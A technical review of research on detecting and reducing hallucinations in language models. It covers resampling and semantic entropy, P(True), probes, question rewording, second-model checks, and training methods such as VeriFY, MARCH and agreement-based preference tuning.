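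Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Llama and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, using closed-book trivia and school science questions. Inconsistent errors fell steeply as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Resampling can therefore catch a smaller share of a larger model's errors. Suppose a small model makes 30 errors per 100 questions and repeats 6 of them in every sample, while a large model makes 12 and also repeats 6. A resampling check that caught every inconsistent error would catch 80% of the small model's errors and 50% of the large model's. The trend comes from two model families released between July and September 2024, so it may not hold for current systems.

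### How the detectors did

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, and a 12B Mistral model, all from 2024. For each model and question set, they built two test sets with the same number of wrong answers. One contained only inconsistent errors and the other only self-consistent ones. They added the same number of right answers to each set. The table averages the AUROC over the four models and both question sets.

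| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions is typical, with AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.46 for semantic entropy. The second is below chance almost by definition. If every error in the set has an entropy of 0, an error can tie with a right answer but never score higher. AUROC counts a tie as half, so it equals half the share of right answers that also have an entropy of 0. If that share is 92%, the AUROC is 0.46.

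The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't resample. Token probabilities do little better than chance on self-consistent errors, as we would expect if the model gives a high probability to whatever it repeats. Even the probes, which use the model's internal states and learn from labelled examples, score 0.10 to 0.14 lower.

P(True), the probability the model assigns to "true" when given a proposed answer, is the best of the three training-free detectors on self-consistent errors. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia, it scored 0.75 on these errors, against 0.45 for semantic entropy. It was ahead in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was Qwen2.5 14B on science, where it scored 0.53 against 0.54. On inconsistent errors, semantic entropy was ahead in all eight.

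The rule that a check should be blind to the draft has a limit, because hiding the draft doesn't help with an error that the model would make anyway, as the medical image tests showed. Showing the answer at least gives the model a different task, judging an answer instead of producing one, and Davidson and colleagues found that models can sometimes judge facts they can't recall.

A model can accept nearly all of its own answers and still rank them usefully, so Kumaran and colleagues' finding that Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong trivia answers when it saw them doesn't rule out useful self-checking. For example, if a model gives its right answers a P(True) of about 0.97 and its wrong ones about 0.90, a yes/no check passes them all, but a threshold of 0.95 separates them. It is therefore better to read the probability and set the threshold on questions with known answers than to ask the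 model for a verdict.

It would make sense to resample first, flag the claims that vary, and use P(True) only on the rest. Tan and colleagues didn't test this combination, and an AUROC of 0.66 would still leave many errors unflagged. P(True) also isn't a replacement for resampling on a normal mix of errors. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) compared the two on 50 hard science questions and found that correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement among samples and 0.19 with P(True), but the margins of error in this small comparison were wide enough to cover the difference.

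### High agreement on reasoning tests

Ding's work is mainly an audit of 265,000 samples that 53 students on a graduate computer science course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which date from April 2025. The students drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. Many of the questions came from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The table counts a question as answered wrongly if the most common answer was wrong.

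| | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Share of those that were wrong | Share of all questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, same students | 62% | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, another group | 59% | 39% | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, that group, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% | 58% |

Out of 100 questions, GPT-4.1's samples reached at least 80% agreement on 77, and about 37 of those answers were wrong. About 15 of the other 23 were also wrong. Trusting only those 77 answers would have lowered the error rate from 52% to just 48%. The smaller model was slightly more accurate and its samples agreed less, so its agreement was a better guide to whether an answer was correct.

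The errors recurred across different prompts. The students wrote their own, and on 28% of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran them. The answer key may be wrong for a few of these questions. On others, the model may favor certain positions in the list of options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer stayed the same under every ordering for only 56% of them, and the mini model's for 35%.

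Ding had no record of the exact model versions that produced the students' samples, so he repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a known version from April 2025. GPT-4.1 again agreed with itself more than the mini model did, at the same accuracy. He also drew ten samples per question from three newer models. Claude Opus 4.7, from 2026, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less consistent, and 20% of its answers with that much agreement were wrong.

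GPQA tests reasoning more than recall, and its multiple-choice questions make it easy to repeat a mistake because they have only three wrong options, whereas a wrong birth date can be any of thousands. The 48% therefore doesn't estimate how often a unanimous claim in a biography is false. The calibration test on SimpleQA in the previous section is better evidence for recall, and there too the models' samples agreed more often than they were right.

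In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested six large reasoning models that make few errors, all released in 2025: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and QwQ-32B. The LSAT, the US law school admission test, gives a passage or argument and five possible answers, so it requires almost no outside facts. Each model answered 77 questions from an April 2025 exam five times. Ku reports that the few errors were identical in all five samples, so majority voting could not correct them.

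Ku's results are more mixed. The six models got 17 first answers wrong on that exam, and voting corrected five of them, which can only happen if the samples disagree. On a larger set of 1,037 older questions, GPT-5 got about 28 first answers wrong. Voting corrected 18 of them and changed no correct answers to wrong ones. Across all six models, voting corrected about 40% of the wrong first answers.

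These figures give a rough estimate of how well resampling would detect errors. GPT-5's five answers differed on about 75 of the 1,037 questions. Flagging those questions would catch at least 18 of its 28 errors, but would also flag up to 57 right answers. So resampling can still find most of a strong model's mistakes on a reasoning test, but the 10 or so that remain after a vote are hard to catch with more samples.

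Consistency between a model's output and its own judgment of that output is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models whose judgments matched their output more often also reproduced more of a set of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across ten models, and the study didn't involve resampling, but it is a reason not to choose a model for self-checking just because it rarely contradicts itself.

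### Rewording the question

SAC3 was an attempt to expose repeated errors by changing what the model sees. The model first writes ten questions that mean the same as the original, and a second prompt removes any that don't. The model answers each of them at temperature 0. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original pair. It has to compare pairs, because "no" to "Does 3691 have any factors besides 1 and itself?" agrees with "yes" to "Is 3691 prime?" The score is the share of pairs that disagree with the original:

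$$Z = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} C\big((x_0,s_0),(x_j,s_j)\big)$$

Here x₀ and s₀ are the original question and answer, x_j and s_j are the reworded question and its answer, k is the number of reworded questions, and C is 0 if the two pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't.

Rewording the questions raised the AUROC for GPT-3.5 from 0.66 to 0.99 on prime numbers, and from 0.56 to nearly 1 on the questions about US senators from the snowballing experiment. These tests were too easy. Every number in the prime-number set was prime, and the researchers had written the false answers themselves, so a model that called every number prime once the question was reworded would have got a perfect score. The gains on open questions are a better guide. AUROC rose from 0.74 to 0.81 on HotpotQA, which needs two facts per answer, and from 0.71 to 0.77 on questions that people had typed into Google. Most of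 the benefit came from the first five rewordings.

Rewording a question probably helps most when the question's form causes the mistake, as with a yes/no question that the model answers before working it out. It should help less with a fact the model has learned wrongly. If a model connects Carnoy with 1904, it will probably answer 1904 to both "When was Carnoy born?" and "What is Carnoy's year of birth?"

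*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) turns this distinction into two definitions. An error is a "semantic illusion" if the model answers at least one rewording of the question correctly, and a "confabulation" if it answers every version incorrectly. The second term is confusing because Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that change from sample to sample. The first definition also counts lucky guesses as correct answers. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten rewordings, so one correct answer is weak evidence that it knows the fact.

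Rewording a prompt can change many of a model's answers. In the abstract of *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) report over 50% inconsistency between prompts on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test, and conclude that detection methods "detect consistency, not correctness". Rewording creates the variation that a resampling check needs, but it will also change some correct answers.

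### Bringing in a second model

SAC3 can also put the original and reworded questions to another model, but that model needs to be able to answer questions on the subject. Zhang and colleagues used two open models from 2023, Falcon 7B and Guanaco 33B. Rewording plus Guanaco raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 on HotpotQA but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 on the Google questions. On the senator questions, the second models refused to answer so often that the check caught only 21% of the false answers with Falcon and 46% with Guanaco, compared with 97% for rewording alone with GPT-3.5.

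Tan and colleagues' remedy has the second model read the answer instead of producing its own. The second model processes the question and the first model's answer in a single pass, and a probe on its internal states gives an error score, s_V. The final score mixes this with the score s_M from a probe on the first model:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_M + \lambda\,s_V$$

The weight λ was chosen on separate validation questions. Adding the second model raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on the other question set. The method takes much less computation than resampling two models, but it needs labelled examples and access to both models' internals.

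Tan and colleagues say a second model helps because models rarely share these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. But Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large, so it probably got many of the questions right. Their comparison of second models suggests that size matters more than independence. For Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, its own probe alone had an AUROC of 0.825.

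| Second model | AUROC with both probes | Weight on the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.879 | 0.85 |

Choosing a model from a different family adds about 0.01, and choosing a much larger model adds 0.03. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best mixture gave the first model no weight. Someone who can run a 70B model could also ask it the question directly. Tan and colleagues didn't compare that approach with their probe.

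We also can't infer much from the 9.6% about what happens when both models are wrong. If Llama got 80 of 100 such questions right, 9.6 shared errors would be almost half of its 20 mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this directly on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (33% expected by chance) and 42% of the time on another (13% expected by chance). The more accurate the models were, the more their errors coincided, even when they came from different companies.

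Ding found the same across newer models. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer on 10 of the 14 questions they both got wrong. Their usual preferences for particular letters would predict about 5. With Opus 4.7 it was 6 out of 12, which could be chance. These figures are higher because each question had only three wrong options, and open questions should produce fewer coincidences. Still, agreement between two strong models is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

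*The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that whether a prompt produces a repeated error or a scattered one depends on the model, so a second model has some chance of exposing an error that the first repeats in every sample. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a check that needs no labels. A second model reads the answer once, and the check measures how improbable the words are under that model, whereas SelfCheckGPT needs several complete new answers.

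### Why a model repeats an error

Tan and colleagues suggest two causes, misconceptions that are common in the training data and biases from later training, but they tested neither.

Evidence that models absorb popular mistakes comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy from five samples had an AUROC of only 0.58 on these questions. The average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, so the model was almost as consistent when it was wrong. We would expect this result if the model had learned the mistakes from its training data, but testing that cause would require changing the data.

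For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues invented 20,000 people, each with a birth city, an employer and four other attributes, and wrote training texts about half of them. They varied the probability that a person's surname determined an attribute, from no link to a complete one. The texts contained no false statements. As the link got stronger, detectors based on token probabilities, attention or internal states got much worse at spotting false answers. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also worked less well, and models with 1 billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

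A model can learn to make confident errors from entirely true data. If most people called Carnoy in its training data came from Dundee, it may place Elspeth there in every sample, whether or not the data mention her. The experiment didn't include resampling, but Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each SimpleQA question from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. The more often the names in a question and its answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles, the more often the ten answers agreed, including when they were wrong. This is only a correlation, because nobody outside the companies can vary the models' training data.

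The second suspected cause is post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Several experiments show that it makes a model's answers less varied. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) tested Olmo 3, an open 7B model whose developers released a copy after every stage. They drew 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much they differed in meaning. The finished assistant kept 34% of the original model's variety, and the reasoning version kept 38%. Versions that had only reinforcement learning, without the earlier stages of fine-tuning on examples and preferences, kept 93%. Switching off the reasoning step didn't bring the variety back.

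*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that the probability of Qwen2.5's most likely answer was 0.59 in the original version and 0.95 in the instruction-tuned version. At those probabilities, if that answer is wrong, the chance that five resamples all repeat it rises from 7% to 77%. The task was to draw at random from a stated distribution, so the size of the change may differ for facts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) used question-answering benchmarks and found that, in three pairs of models, instruction tuning consistently raised confidence but changed accuracy little.

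A narrower range of answers can be an improvement, since some of the variety that Olmo 3 lost consisted of wrong answers. None of these experiments measured how many false claims a model repeated in every sample before and after post-training, so the link between narrower answers and self-consistent errors is plausible but untested.

The closest thing to a test is *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, though it runs in the other direction. It reports that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on one question set. Its remedy is to train the model on several wordings of each correct answer. After this training, semantic entropy missed 19.0% of hallucinations on the Google questions, down from 33.7%, at a threshold that passes 80% of correct answers. Training on different wordings of true answers made the false ones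 vary in meaning, which suggests that some repeated errors reflect a narrow habit of answering more than a firm false belief.

The training lowered Llama's accuracy on trivia from 69% to 61%. For Qwen2.5 7B on trivia, ordinary fine-tuning with one wording per answer raised the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80, almost as much as training with several, so the benefit didn't come only from the variety. A second version, which trained the model to prefer varied sets of answers over repetitive ones, kept Llama's trivia accuracy at 69% and raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.82.

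## Training a model to check itself before answering (VeriFY)

Developers can also train a model to check its answers as it writes them. *Do I Really Know?* introduces VeriFY, a method that fine-tunes a model on written examples of checking. The trained model answers, checks and decides in one pass, without resampling or separate prompts. Researchers in Qatar tested VeriFY on eight open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using short-answer, closed-book questions.

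### One training example

VeriFY builds each example, called a trace, from a trivia question with a known answer. The table shows one trace, built from a question about who was US president when the first Peanuts cartoon came out.

| Stage | Content | Written by | Could the writer see the first answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | Eisenhower | The model in training | – |
| Check question | Which US leader held office in the year the strip first appeared? | Gemma 3 27B, a stronger model | Yes, and the correct answer |
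| Answer to the check question | Truman | The model in training | No |
| Second attempt at the original question | Truman | The model in training | No, only the check question and its answer |
| Judgment | Inconsistent | Gemma 3 27B | Yes |
| Final reply | The model says it doesn't know enough to answer | Follows from the judgment | – |

If the first answer and the second attempt agree, the trace ends with the answer instead of a refusal.

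In this example, the second answer, Truman, was right, but the trace still ends in a refusal. Chain-of-Verification would have offered Truman as a correction. VeriFY therefore withholds some facts that the model can recall when someone rewords the question. Refusing is still reasonable when the model can't tell which of its two answers to trust, since most changed answers in the self-review experiments were wrong.

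### The first answer stays in view

When the model being trained generated its training data, it answered the check question without seeing its first answer, as in factored verification. After training, though, it writes the whole trace as one text, so its first answer is in the context when it answers the check question. The joint version of Chain-of-Verification has the same weakness.

The training data may offset some of the anchoring. Its answers came from prompts without the first answer, and whenever the first answer was wrong, the second attempt differs from it, so the data contains no example in which a check confirms an error. We don't know if this is enough, because the paper doesn't compare the trained model with one that answers the check question in a separate prompt.

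One result suggests that a model can learn the steps of a check without learning to reject answers. After training on its own traces, Gemma-2-9B declined 16.0% of questions. After training on traces from a Qwen model of similar size, it declined only 1.5%, compared with 0.9% before any training, so its checks must have upheld nearly every first answer. Traces from the smaller Gemma-2-2B worked about as well as its own, with 16.8% declined. The paper suggests that this is because model families represent uncertainty differently.

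The check question can also reveal the first answer. The researchers tried nine kinds of question and used the best four. If a model has wrongly named Toronto as the capital of Canada, a rephrased question asks which city is the official seat of the national government, without mentioning Toronto. In the paper's examples, the three kinds ranked next for the smaller test model all mention Toronto. One asks when and why Toronto became the capital. Rephrasing had the best combined score on both models, but led by less than one point.

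### Loss masking

Fine-tuning makes the text in the examples more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning on the Peanuts trace would therefore teach the model to answer "Eisenhower" as well as to check the answer. Loss masking prevents this by leaving the false stages out of the loss, the quantity that training reduces:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\ \sum_{t\in s_j}\log p_\theta(t \mid \text{question, all earlier text})$$

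Here s_j is stage j of the trace, t is a token in it, and H_j is 1 if the stage contains a false answer and 0 if it doesn't. The false stage stays in the context, so the model learns what to write after a wrong answer without learning to write the wrong answer. The researchers compared the first answer and the second attempt with the reference answer. The check question has no reference answer, so they used two judge models for it.

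This version is called minimal masking. A stricter version, span masking, leaves out everything up to and including the last false stage, so if the second attempt had also been wrong, only the judgment and the refusal would have counted.

Minimal masking raised the share of right answers in all eight models, by 1.2 to 8.4 percentage points compared with training on the full traces. It lowered the share of wrong answers in only three models and raised it in the other five, so its main effect was to make the models answer more often. This is probably because every trace with a wrong first answer ends in a refusal. Without masking, a model learns to write more wrong first answers and then decline, including on some questions it could have answered.

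### Which traces the training keeps

The researchers kept only traces in which the judgment matched the truth.

| | Second attempt agrees | Second attempt disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | Kept, ends with the answer | Discarded |
| First answer wrong | Discarded | Kept, ends with a refusal |

The discarded traces at the bottom left contain the self-consistent errors, where the model gave the same wrong answer twice. Keeping them would have meant training the model to refuse even though its two answers agreed, which contradicts the rule that the traces teach. Without them, whenever two answers agree in the training data, they are correct, so the model learns nothing about errors it repeats. VeriFY therefore misses these errors, as resampling does.

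Knowledge probing, one of the methods compared below, avoids this gap by fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" to every question it got wrong, whether or not it would repeat the error. This may partly explain why knowledge probing left fewer wrong answers than VeriFY on Gemma-2-9B, although it also declined far more questions.

### Right, wrong and declined answers

The table gives results on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, as percentages of all questions. The sampling baseline returns the first answer if at least half of the resamples support it. The VeriFY rows show results with minimal masking.

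| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma-2-9B**, untrained | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 22 |
| Knowledge probing | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 | 10 |
| Sampling | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 13 |
| VeriFY | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 12 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, untrained | 79.9 | 14.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Knowledge probing | 70.2 | 9.5 | 20.3 | 12 |
| Sampling | 58.4 | 2.1 | 39.5 | 3 |
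| VeriFY | 75.0 | 10.1 | 15.0 | 12 |

For Gemma, VeriFY more than halved the wrong answers and lost fewer than three right answers per 100 questions. It did slightly better than sampling on both measures. For Llama, sampling removed most of the wrong answers but also about a quarter of the right ones.

The sampling baseline was at a disadvantage because the small model itself judged whether its samples agreed, while Gemma 3 27B supplied the judgments for VeriFY's training data. The paper notes that the smaller Llama and Qwen models often judged consistency badly. With Qwen2.5-3B, sampling cut the share of right answers from 55.5% to 14.8%. A stronger judge might have kept more of Llama's right answers too.

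VeriFY's lead over sampling was also small on other question sets. Gemma-2-9B, trained with VeriFY only on trivia, answered 54% of the HotpotQA questions, and 44% of those answers were wrong. Sampling had almost the same error rate and kept slightly fewer right answers. VeriFY's practical advantage is that it uses less computation, since it needs one longer reply, while sampling needs several replies and a comparison for each.

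The paper concludes that a model has to learn this kind of reasoning in training, not from a prompt. The evidence is that the model declined too many questions when an unrelated question and answer were inserted into the prompt, but that insertion is a weak substitute for a check. A fairer comparison, which the researchers didn't try, would have been to prompt a model without this training through the same steps, as Chain-of-Verification does.

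### The price of an error

The better method for Llama depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer loses λ points. Over 100 questions, VeriFY scores 75.0 − 10.1λ and sampling scores 58.4 − 2.1λ, so VeriFY scores higher only when λ is below about 2.1. VeriFY would therefore suit a quiz player, while someone looking up drug doses would be better off with sampling. At λ = 1, the untrained model scores about the same as VeriFY (65.1 against 64.9).

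*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) uses the general form of this rule. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it pays only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

For every 100 questions, VeriFY gave about 25 more answers than sampling, about 17 of them right and 8 wrong. These extra answers were therefore about 68% accurate, which is the break-even accuracy at λ = 2.1.

Users of the sampling method can also change its cutoff, for example by accepting an answer that only a third of the samples support, but VeriFY's balance between answering and abstaining is fixed once training ends. The paper reports only one cutoff for sampling, so the Llama rows compare a method that answered 60% of the questions with one that answered 85%.

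Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such comparisons in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, with each method answering the same share of questions, but they didn't test VeriFY. They used three models and three sets of closed-book questions. One method, TruthRL, trains a model by trial and error, with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. On average, 26.9% of TruthRL's answers were wrong, against 31.3% when semantic entropy filtered answers from the same models without this training.

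TruthRL did better because its training also taught the model to answer more questions correctly, not because it was better at choosing when to decline. With either method, about 84% of the withheld answers would have been wrong. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model only for accuracy and then filtered its answers by semantic entropy, the error rate was 27.4%, close to TruthRL's. With a probe as the filter, it was 26.0%. R-Tuning, a fine-tuning method similar to knowledge probing, did worse than semantic entropy on the untrained model (29.0% against 23.6%). VeriFY needs the same test before its results can be credited to a learned check.

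Changing the penalty in training doesn't give much control either. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with different rewards for refusing, and the share of questions answered varied by less than five points in eight of nine settings. *Honesty Is a Race* reports a more extreme result for a small Qwen model that started out 70% accurate on school mathematics. When the penalty made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy, the model passed that threshold within 40 training steps, so it kept answering 94% of the problems. When the threshold was 90%, accuracy reached only 77% to 80%, and the model stopped answering altogether.

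Another option is to train a separate checker without changing the answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used 8,000 examples to train a small add-on to Qwen3-14B that predicts whether an answer to a question is right. On TriviaQA, the system answered 31% of questions and got 14.5% of those wrong, while a filter based on the original model's P(True) answered 20% and got 23.0% wrong. Training the model itself to decline gave inconsistent results across repeated runs.

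The trained checker transferred poorly to questions people had typed into Google. It still beat the P(True) filter there, but 43% of the answers it let through were wrong. At the penalties Terven and colleagues used, it scored below a system that declines every question. They graded by exact wording, which rejects some right answers, but correcting a sample of the grades by hand didn't change this result.

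### MARCH: a blind checker with documents

*MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained one model, Llama 3.1 8B, by having it play three roles. The Solver answers a question from a set of retrieved documents. The Proposer turns the answer into short questions, each paired with the Solver's claim. The Checker answers those questions from the documents without seeing the Solver's answer or its claims. It answers several times, and the reward is 0 if every claim matches the majority answer and −1 otherwise. This reward trains the model as both Solver and Checker.

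The method doesn't need an answer key. On four tests of whether an answer agrees with its source documents, the average score rose from 55% to about 75%. Li and colleagues reported the version of the model that scored best across all their tests, which makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new data. They also didn't try a Checker that could see the answer, so it's unclear how much hiding the answer helped.

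MARCH avoids the main weakness of VeriFY because its Checker can read the documents. If the Solver misreads a document, a fresh reading can expose the mistake, much as MirageCheck does by returning to the image. The Checker could repeat an error from memory only if it ignored the documents. MARCH is therefore weak evidence of how well blind checking would work closed-book.

VeriFY's check is also narrow, because the Proposer asks only about numbers. In one example, the Solver describes a form of parkinsonism found on Guadeloupe, including its symptoms, the affected brain regions and a suspected dietary cause. The Proposer writes five questions, all about percentages, so the check would miss a wrong brain region.

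The reward also favors answers with fewer numbers. If each number has a 95% chance of matching, an answer with three numbers avoids the penalty 86% of the time, while an answer with ten avoids it only 60% of the time. Li and colleagues found that the number of questions fell during training, and fell more steeply when they also trained the Checker. Instructing the Proposer to write at least three questions largely stopped the decline.

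### Agreement as a training signal

Training on a model's agreement with itself predates VeriFY. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled ten biographies of each of 296 people from Llama 1 7B. GPT-3.5 split each biography into claims and turned each claim into a question, which Llama answered 20 times. A claim's score was the share of answers in the largest group of matching answers, and a biography's score was the average over its claims. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the better text in each pair, and treated the higher-scoring biography as the better one.

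For comparison, they also trained models on pairs they had scored against Wikipedia. The table gives the average number of facts per biography for 59 other people.

| | Llama 1, right | Llama 1, wrong | Llama 2, right | Llama 2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 13.8 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 5.2 |
| Trained on agreement | 10.6 | 2.9 | 11.3 | 2.1 |
| Trained on Wikipedia scores | 14.8 | 3.8 | 17.1 | 2.0 |

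Training on either agreement or Wikipedia scores removed most of the wrong facts. Agreement also removed some right facts, while the Wikipedia scores increased the number of right facts. This is what we would expect if agreement teaches a model to leave out claims it is unsure of, since leaving claims out can't add right facts. On medical questions, training on agreement didn't reduce Llama 1's wrong facts (6.3 before, 6.9 after).

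The score compares the new answers only with each other, as Bouchard and colleagues' version of semantic entropy does, so a claim can get a perfect score even if all 20 answers contradict it. Errors that the model repeats consistently also get a perfect score, so training can reinforce them.

Later work changed both the training signal and the amount of text it applies to. *Self-Alignment for Factuality* (2024) used the model's own evaluation of its answers instead of agreement. *FactAlign* (2024) trained on a verdict for each sentence rather than one for the whole text. *Mask-DPO* (2025) ignored wrong sentences in the preferred text and right sentences in the rejected text, which is close to VeriFY's loss masking. *FLAME* (2024) found that models that learned to follow instructions better wrote longer answers with more errors, and that training for factuality alone could make them less helpful.

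Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, warn that rewards based on a model's own majority vote can reinforce its mistakes, and use a second model's probabilities instead. *Position* (2026) argues for training models to be consistent, but only alongside a reward for correct answers, because a model could otherwise be consistent trivially, for example by giving every question the same reply.

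*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains a model on questions with known answers, rewarding it when its right answers agree with each other and when its wrong answers differ from each other. If this works, a repeated answer becomes better evidence of truth, and a later resampling check could catch errors that the model would otherwise have repeated. Tian and colleagues' method instead treats agreement as a sign of truth from the start.
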